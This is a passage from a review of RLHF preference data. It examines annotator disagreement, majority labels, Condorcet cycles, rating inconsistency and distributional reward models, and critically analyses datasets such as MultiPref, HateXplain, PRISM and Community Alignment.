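| Exaggeration in ordinary RLHF (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Only that consistent choices count for more | Yes |
| Charges for influence (Park and colleagues) | How the rule and the charges work | Yes |
| Reweighting by accuracy (Hao and Duan) | What customers are likely to prefer | No, only about their own weight |
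| Voting by question, random dictatorship (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Nothing about the others | Yes |

The objection is strong against the first three results, because contractors who see a few answers at a time cannot learn that B is the main rival of A, or that formality happens to accompany the answer they want. It is weaker against exaggeration, which requires no information about the other annotators. People who feel strongly about a subject may exaggerate without planning to, by always choosing the side they favour.

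Under a strategyproof rule, people who know nothing about the others also do best by reporting honestly. Under random dictatorship, they do not need to know how much weight the developer gives each person, as long as those weights do not depend on the reports. But strategyproofness gives annotators who do not care about the outcome no reason to answer carefully instead of clicking at random.

Charges could make annotators who care only about money less honest. They pay least when their report doesn't change the pooled opinion, so their best strategy is to guess the consensus and repeat it. Reweighting suits paid annotators better because a developer can tie pay to weight, although the developer is then paying them to predict customers' tastes.

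Many people who supply preferences are users of the system or others it affects, rather than hired annotators. The donors and recipients who shaped 412 Food Rescue's system had a direct interest in where the food went, and users who rate a chatbot's answers will keep using it. They may also know one another's views, which brings them closer to the conditions that the first three results assume.

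## Preference datasets: what the majority label leaves out

How much information a majority label loses depends on how often annotators disagree, what they disagree about, and whether the outvoted ones meant their answers. Researchers can't determine this from most preference datasets, because the creators collected only one judgment per comparison or published only the merged labels. Nvidia even left the examples with the most disagreement out of the public version of its HelpSteer2 dataset. A few datasets keep every annotator's answer.

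### How often people disagree about the same two answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref, for their paper *Diverging Preferences*. For MultiPref, 189 annotators compared about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with four people judging each pair. They said which answer was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States scored answers from 1 to 5, with three to five people scoring each of 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a one-point gap between a person's scores for the two answers as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

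A pair counts as divergent if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. Length was the most common cause. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and the annotators disagreed. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

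| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible for disagreements about length and formatting. But the conclusion relies on three of the paper's authors inferring why strangers disagreed, and the three agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

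Merging the labels hides disagreement from the reward model. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and checked whether its score gaps were smaller on divergent pairs than on agreed ones. In random draws of one pair of each kind, the divergent pair had the smaller gap 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual label did not help (44% and 49%), although in theory it should give divergent pairs smaller gaps. A likely reason is that the model had to score texts it had never seen and had learned little about which texts divide people. A reward model that predicts the spread of opinion as well as the average still detected disagreement only weakly (62% and 58%), with almost the same accuracy at picking the preferred answer.

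### Dissent and error look alike

Annotators' mistakes and real differences of opinion can produce the same rate of disagreement. Suppose everyone holds the same view of every item, but each annotator picks the wrong one of two labels 20% of the time. Three annotators will then fail to agree on 48% of items. Three annotators drawn at random will disagree just as often if nobody makes mistakes but 20% of people hold the opposite view on each item. The majority label removes errors in the first case, but in the second it removes the view held by a fifth of the population on each item.

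A real dataset comes close to this figure. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

Annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts in HateXplain, and 405 of those splits (42.6%) were between hate speech and offensive language. Muhumuza and colleagues' main claim gives this percentage for all disagreement in the dataset. In the other 545 splits, at least one annotator called the post normal, so more than half of the splits were about whether the post was objectionable at all. Annotators also split most often on offensive posts (68%, against 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal posts). Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people draw the line in different places. Careless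 labelling could produce a similar pattern, because "offensive" is the middle category and annotators can err in either direction.

Muhumuza and colleagues' better evidence comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the words both had highlighted made up on average 59% of the words either had highlighted. The figure for annotators who agreed was 57%, which is not significantly different. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This is evidence against misreading as the cause of the disagreements, but some annotators may have read a post properly and had no settled threshold, so they might label it differently on another day. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences from noise.

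Adding annotators would not be enough either. With a hundred people per item, both of the populations above would still split about 80 to 20. To tell them apart, researchers need several answers from each person, on the same item or on similar ones, just as they do to tell firm disagreement from general indifference.

Small panels also often miss minority views. If 20% of people hold a view, a panel of three random annotators has a 51% chance of including nobody who holds it, and only a 10% chance of having a majority who do. With ten annotators, the chance of including nobody who holds it falls to 11%. A unanimous label from three people is therefore weak evidence of consensus.

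Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on HateXplain's majority labels. It was right on 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of split ones. The second figure is less poor than it looks, because when annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen member of the panel matches the majority only 67% of the time. The drawback of merging annotators' labels is clearer in the classifier's confidence, which averaged 71% when it was wrong about posts on the hate/offensive boundary. A version that learned each annotator's labels separately was appropriately less sure, at 50%, but also less accurate on split posts.

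### When several answers are acceptable

Making annotators choose a single answer can create disagreement where there was none. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), annotators could accept as many answers as they liked. The researchers selected 44 Malaysians and, after filtering for quality and completeness, analysed the judgments of 20, who came from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous East Malaysian backgrounds. Each of 107 prompts about local life went to three of these annotators, who marked each of three chatbot answers as acceptable or not. The paper gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

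On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each won approval from two or more of the three judges. A single-winner rule would discard all but one of these answers, and Chua and colleagues call the discarded ones a hidden consensus. But the judges accepted 65% of the answers they saw (625 of 963). If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of approval by at least two judges, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The 79% therefore reflects how often the judges accepted answers and is not evidence that they agreed on which ones were good.

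The study also found that in 225 of 321 cases (70%), a single judge accepted more than one answer to the same prompt. If the researchers had asked for only one favourite, they would have recorded an acceptable answer as a loser in each of those cases.

Tie-breaking adds a further distortion. On 44 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most approvals. Chua and colleagues count 57 wins for the answers in position A, 36 for B and 14 for C, although B had the most approvals overall (220, against 212 for A and 193 for C). Ties were probably broken in alphabetical order, which would produce this pattern. In training data, a tie broken this way looks the same as a real preference.

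### Who votes, and what they can vote for

Researchers have known for some years that the choice of annotators matters. Chua and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Prabhakaran and colleagues, which found that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, in which models' opinions were closest to those of liberal, educated Westerners. With two larger datasets, researchers can study who gains and who loses when developers pool feedback.

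*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, four of them about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four different models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The ratings capture the strength of a preference as well as its direction, although one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

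Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so each prompt normally has one judge, and the dataset cannot be used to measure directly how often people disagree about the same answer. Some participants did ask the same question. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, and their preferences differed. Kirk and colleagues also measured disagreement by which model people rated highest. In the sample matched to the United States population, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

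Kirk and colleagues infer from this that no single model will satisfy everyone. The inference is reasonable, but the most popular model, which came first 45% of the time, could still be a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority would prefer it to each rival. With four models, chance would put each one first 25% of the time. If a model beat each of its three rivals 77% of the time, and those results were independent, it would come first about 46% of the time.

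The researchers also simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. They drew panels from the United States and British samples, found the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how the wider population rated that model. Smaller panels chose worse models. In the American data, panels of 100 white people chose models that left non-white people worse off than the models chosen by panels of 100 representative people. The white panels' choices served the whole population slightly better on average, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred those panels.

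Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that people with minority preferences often have no answer to vote for that reflects them. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Three answers were written to differ in values, for example by offering a grieving user religious comfort, secular comfort or a balance of the two. The fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

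Participants' choices varied widely, with most people near the middle. The answers that 21 language models gave in English clustered at the secular end and at the end that stresses self-expression over security, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis may overstate this gap because it excludes cases in which participants picked the ordinary model answer, which people happy with a typical chatbot could have chosen.

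Developers usually ask annotators to choose among several answers sampled independently from a model. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that stressed security 30% of the time. When they instead asked the model to write four answers together that reflected diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. If every answer is secular, a religious annotator's vote records only which secular answer they dislike least. Neither keeping individual labels nor using a better voting rule can recover the missing preference.

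The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers call this the first preference dataset with several annotators per prompt, which appears to conflict with MultiPref's four judgments on each pair. Ten annotators give a much better estimate of how opinion divides than four. Because the typical annotator completed 26 conversations, researchers can also check whether the same people dissent repeatedly.

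### Whether real majorities form cycles

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* is the source of the claim that Condorcet cycles are almost certain. With at least three annotators and n answers, it puts the probability of a cycle at no less than

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The bound approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, not the number of annotators, as Dong and colleagues describe it. It also assumes random rankings, although one version lets some answers be more popular than others.

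No published study appears to have measured how often majority preferences between chatbot answers form cycles. The datasets above could not show a cycle, because finding one requires several people's comparisons of every pair among at least three answers.

| Dataset | What each person recorded | Why it cannot show a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, HelpSteer2 | A comparison or scores for two answers | There are only two answers |
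| PRISM | Scores for up to four answers | Each prompt normally has one judge, whose scores are always in order |
| Hidden Consensus | Accept or reject, for three answers | Majorities always follow the number of acceptances |
| Community Alignment | A favourite among four answers | First choices leave the order of the other answers open |

*TASTE* (2026) is a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs in which five raters rank four designs for each prompt. Its checks include a test for majority cycles. If the five raters ranked the designs at random, between 14% and 28% of prompts would contain a cycle, so an observed rate in that range would suggest noise rather than organised factions.

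Several other papers report cycles, but not among human voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found them in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy and running time, and a subject counted if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested for inconsistent loops in the verdicts of language models acting as judges. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles on purpose by switching the criterion from one comparison to the next, for instance from honesty to helpfulness.

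Developers may also remove cycles before anyone counts them. The data pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects comparisons, or reduces their weight, when they create cycles that conflict with a reward model checked against human labels. This makes sense when a cycle comes from mislabelling, but if the majority's preferences really are cyclic, the pipeline replaces them with a ranking that the voters do not have.

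### When a majority label is defensible

The best argument for majority labels is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 100%. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

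| Annotators | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Each condition can fail in preference data. Many questions have no correct answer, such as whether 53 words about a necklace are better than 356. Competence can fail when an error is hard to spot. If an answer contains an invented reference and only one annotator in three checks it, the majority will usually approve the answer, and adding similar annotators will make approval more likely. Independence fails when the same thing misleads everybody. If confident wording misleads all the annotators on one item in ten, the majority's accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many annotators there are.

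Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles.

Under **extension**, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers said the model was aligned to their preferences and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when hiring annotators. An annotator who departs from the designers' view is mistaken by definition, so a majority label is usually appropriate.

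When labels are treated as evidence, annotators are assumed to know something the designers don't. The jury theorem can justify a majority label when annotators report on a fact, but not when they report on what a community thinks, because the aim is then to estimate how opinion is divided. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, a panel of 101 will return the label "offensive" 98% of the time. That label correctly identifies the larger side but leaves out the other 40%.

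On the **authority** view, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public, as a legislature does. Coyne requires that they be a random or representative sample and that the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. Legislatures commonly settle disputes by majority rule, which is easier to justify when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. A group that disagrees with the majority on every item cannot expect that. Coyne therefore leaves the choice between majority labels and vote shares to further moral argument.

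Apart from dissent and error, annotators may also disagree because they are judging answers by different standards. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that someone given that instruction may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion.

When HateXplain's annotators disagree, the right label depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If it means "breaks this website's rules", the majority vote is a sensible guess at what the website's owners would say. If it means "people find this hateful", the label should be the share of annotators who found the post hateful. If it means "this harms the people it describes", those people may recognise harm that other annotators miss. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the targeted communities, with voluntary participation,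 proper pay and mental-health support, because the work exposes them to abuse.

Coyne advises developers to split annotation into separate questions and choose a role for each. For the disagreements in MultiPref, developers could ask qualified annotators whether an answer contains an error and keep the majority verdict. They could record preferences about length as the share of annotators who favor each option, or let each user choose the length.

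## Tests of whether recorded choices express what people want

Splitting annotation into clearer questions helps only if annotators have answers to them. The theorems and most of the dataset studies treat a recorded choice as a preference plus random error. A few researchers have tested this assumption, mainly by checking whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again.

### What a recorded choice can hide

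Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an annotator who scores a chatbot's answer at 70 out of 100 may have no opinion and enter a number because the task requires one. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related.

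An annotator may also form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Two annotators may read the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Asking them again won't reveal this, because each will answer consistently.

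Finally, even when an annotator holds a settled view, the score leaves out the reasons for it. A choice between two answers also leaves out how strongly the annotator holds it, as the theorems on average benefit show.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people wrote prompts and rated chatbots' answers to them. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts with similar lists. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, but used a lower threshold of 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice.

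They then compared the two scores one person had given each pair. They counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent, because 15 points is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9% overall. The two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the appendix uses 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and finds 54.9% inconsistent. The average gap printed beside the 19.9%, 23.7 points, also looks too large for the smaller set. Even if every consistent pair differed by 14 points, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by about 63 points on average to produce it.

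The larger set may hardly measure inconsistency, because people are expected to score different answers differently. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four answers to one prompt, which make up to six pairs, so the dataset could contain about 48,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt.

The smaller set has the same weakness. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 have identical prompts but only 65 have identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator may just have liked one answer more.

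### The 44 exact repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. This left 44 pairs, with gaps of 15 to 90 points, and they classified these pairs by hand.

| Category | Typical sign | Pairs | Average gap | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing in the exchange to have a preference about | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | Exclude, or count for less |
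| Constructed preference | Several reasonable ways to judge the answer | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, such as a high score for an answer that only repeats the prompt | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Moderate scores on a question of values | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Use for training |

One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". In another case, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed the second case as a constructed preference, because one can see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

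These cases show that some people contradict themselves badly, but not how common non-attitudes are among annotators, because the researchers selected only pairs with different scores. The filter also did not require the earlier conversation to match, and that context might affect how someone rates a reply to "thank you".

The categories depend on the researchers' own view of what people could have preferences about. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. They then cite the strong link between content and category as support for the classification, which is close to circular because they classified the cases partly by content. Other explanations are also possible, such as a slider that nobody moved, since several of the published examples include a score of exactly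 50.

Only four of the 44 pairs concerned contested values, and the researchers classed none of those four as non-attitudes. The results therefore give little support to the paper's claim that these failures are common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment, though they do give developers a reason to leave greetings out of preference data.

### The same request in different words

In PluriHarms people rated prompts, so differences between answers can't explain the gaps. But all 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged that four of those pairs differ in harm. One prompt asks how a school records grades, for example, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. An annotator who rates the second as clearly more harmful is doing what the researchers expected. By the appendix's figures, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent"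 observations are of this kind. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definition would require more than 240 large gaps.)

The other three pairs are a fairer test because each makes the same request in different words. Of 281 observations on these pairs, 70.8% had gaps of 15 points or less, 12.5% had gaps of 16 to 30, and 16.7% had gaps of more than 30.

| Request | Average score for each wording | Gap above 30 points |
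|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The security pair is good evidence of instability. The average ratings are almost equal, but more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, some up and some down. The reactor pair is less clear, because annotators on average rated one wording 15 points lower. That wording mentions maximising power output, and some annotators may have taken it for a more ordinary engineering question. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone else should check those judgments.

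On the four pairs that differ in harm, the milder request scored at least 16 points above the more harmful one in 7.9% of observations. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these observations as non-attitudes, but accept that they could reflect values the researchers do not share. The researchers also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) gave clearly different scores to equivalent prompts.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

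Inconsistency matters more for training if it pushes the results in one direction. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of that annotator's scores.

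A ratio of 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those with above-median ratios.

The researchers next drew five annotators at a time and recorded whether a majority scored each prompt above 50. They report that removing the less consistent annotators flips this majority judgment for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half votes, compared with drawing from everyone, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half votes. The reported figure may combine these counts, since their sum, 28, is 18.7% of 150 prompts. If the analysis covered 150 prompts, removing the less consistent half flips only about 11% of them.

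The paper also claims that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half shifts the overall average by about half that much.

The ratio is a doubtful measure of unstable preferences, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who scores everything about self-harm near 100 gets a lower ratio than one who scores a question about warning signs low and a request for methods high, although the second annotator may be judging more carefully. Annotators with low ratios could therefore look stricter even if everyone's preferences were equally stable. Removing those with high ratios might then remove a real, more permissive view of harm.

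No one has shown how such filtering affects a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they describe the filtering's effect on performance as an open question.

### Objections and the cost of checking

Carelessness could explain many of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so developers couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different people. These findings are evidence that the inconsistency doesn't come from a few bad annotators, but they don't rule out ordinary lapses of attention, which anyone can have and which are more likely on dull material.

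Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the categories call for different remedies, in response to the objection that training already allows for noise and a richer statistical model could handle the rest. A developer should discard a non-attitude, for instance, but might learn something from a constructed preference once the wording is fixed. That is reasonable, but the developer has to be able to tell them apart, and the researchers concede that the two can produce identical answers.

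They answer the objection that their tests cost too much by proposing a cheap version. Developers could repeat about 5% of items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that each annotator sees at least 15 to 20 repeats. On a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. It would also show how often people contradict themselves on the same item, which the 44 selected cases cannot show.

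### Annotators under strain

Annotators' choices might also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. They call a lasting change like this a rater state shift. Their paper offers definitions, a model with illustrative numbers, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on whether such shifts happen. The evidence it cites on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say direct evidence from people who rank chatbot answers is limited.

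The model shows why adding annotators might not help. If a fraction f of labels come from people in a shifted state, and the shift raises the chance of picking a reassuring answer by δ, the overall share who pick it rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a 50% share becomes 53%. The resulting reward gap is only 0.12, but with a tilt strength of 10, a chatbot that initially gave both answers equally often would give the reassuring one 77% of the time.

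The choices of annotators who share an employer and a schedule may also shift together. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the average less precise but does not change its bias.

Repeating items within a session would probably miss this problem, because an annotator under strain both times may answer consistently. The paper's most direct prediction is that the preference for reassurance grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this prediction requires companies' records of what each annotator saw and when. The planned pilot would instead compare three versions of an open language model on 200 prompts. It would test the proposed measures of emotional style, but not whether annotators' strain caused any differences.

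### Response time as a clue to strength

A stable preference can still be weak. The time a person takes to choose is easy to record and gives a clue to the preference's strength. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological research in which people decided faster when they had stronger preferences.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. A person's evidence about two options wanders at random but drifts towards the better one at a rate d, the difference in value between them. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches +½, and the second if it reaches −½. The chance of picking the first is then σ(d), the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the evidence moves by d per unit of time on average,

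average end point / average decision time = d.

Unlike choice probabilities, this ratio keeps rising in proportion to d. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add information when preferences are strong and choices hardly vary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot always adapt correctly to new users from examples of their choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

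These results assume that the developer knows which answers come from people with the same preferences. In the earlier population, where 60% mildly favour y and 40% strongly favour y′, the drift rates are 2 and −6, and under the model the second group decides in less than half the time. The ratios calculated separately for each group are 2 and −6, so the population average is −1.2, which correctly favours y′. Pooling everyone's answers before calculating the ratio gives +0.2, which favours y. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* assumes several annotators of each type who share the same preferences.

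Tests on real comparisons of chatbot answers are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's choices by speed and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. Ranking within annotators accounts for some people being slower than others. With simulated response times, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It performed poorly on the real response times in MultiPref. Annotators there also had to record reasons and other details, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength of preference.

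Kaufmann and colleagues tried two other signals on MultiPref. Using annotators' own labels of each preference as slight or clear improved the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points. But agreement does not measure how strongly anyone feels. If three annotators mildly favour one answer and the fourth strongly favours the other, this signal still gives the pair a small gap in the majority's favour.

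### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfectly measured preferences would be the wrong target. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and a preference records only that one option ranks above another. Two annotators might prefer the same answer, one because it admits uncertainty and the other because it is short. Their labels would match, but they might disagree about the next pair of answers, and a developer who knows only the labels couldn't predict this.

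Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one score can represent even one person's values. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better without thinking them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide the choice, but it may not. A forced choice still records one option as preferred, and a Bradley-Terry model treats options that are chosen equally often as equally good.

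One proposal is to train AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, such as what makes a good assistant, with the people affected negotiating those standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) develops the same argument. It holds that annotators' labels are judgments about whether an answer is good of its kind, and should not be confused with users' own preferences. It adds that the labels stay fixed after collection while users and the world keep changing.

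The best defence of using choices accepts much of this and treats choices as evidence about the standard. Halpern and colleagues note that people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it. Finding out what a good assistant does therefore still requires judgments of particular answers. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a long list of comparisons gives little guidance in new situations.

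Asking people about standards raises the same measurement problems. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people may endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. "AI should be honest" might also get a different level of support from "AI should not deceive users". They accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task. They also agree that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be defensible, provided the variation comes from considerations that matter and not from wording or presentation order.

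This defence is strongest when annotators answer consistently and know which standard to apply. Developers still need a way to pool conflicting answers and to distinguish annotators who misapply the standard from those who reject it. Short written reasons like those in Community Alignment would help them make that distinction.

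## Training experiments that compare pooled and separated preferences

Careful annotators can contradict each other because they apply different standards, and the reward model isn't given the standard behind each label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

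In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school pupils on college admissions, and its users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares most users a minor annoyance but deprives poorer users of information they need to afford college.

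### Two standards in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in one part of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. A reward model trained on the original labels could infer the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

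They then trained reward models based on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, and ran two tests. The first used 187 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with a safe reply and a harmful one, and the test measured how often each model scored the harmful reply higher. The second test measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' judgments about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

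Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and sets the chance that answer a beats answer b at

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)).

An answer gets a large standard deviation σ if its win rate depends little on its opponent, as it might if some people love the answer and others hate it. A second version gives each answer a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. With either version, a cautious developer can rank answers by a low percentile of their distributions instead of the mean. The researchers used the 1st percentile, which in the first version is μ − 2.33σ, where μ is the mean.

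| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
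| Ten scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Only the cautious ranking improved on the single-score model. At best, it reduced failures from 47 to 25 out of 187, with helpfulness accuracy two points below the single-score model's. When replies were ranked by the mean of the predicted distribution, both new versions scored the harmful reply higher more often than the single-score model did. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on any of these rewards.

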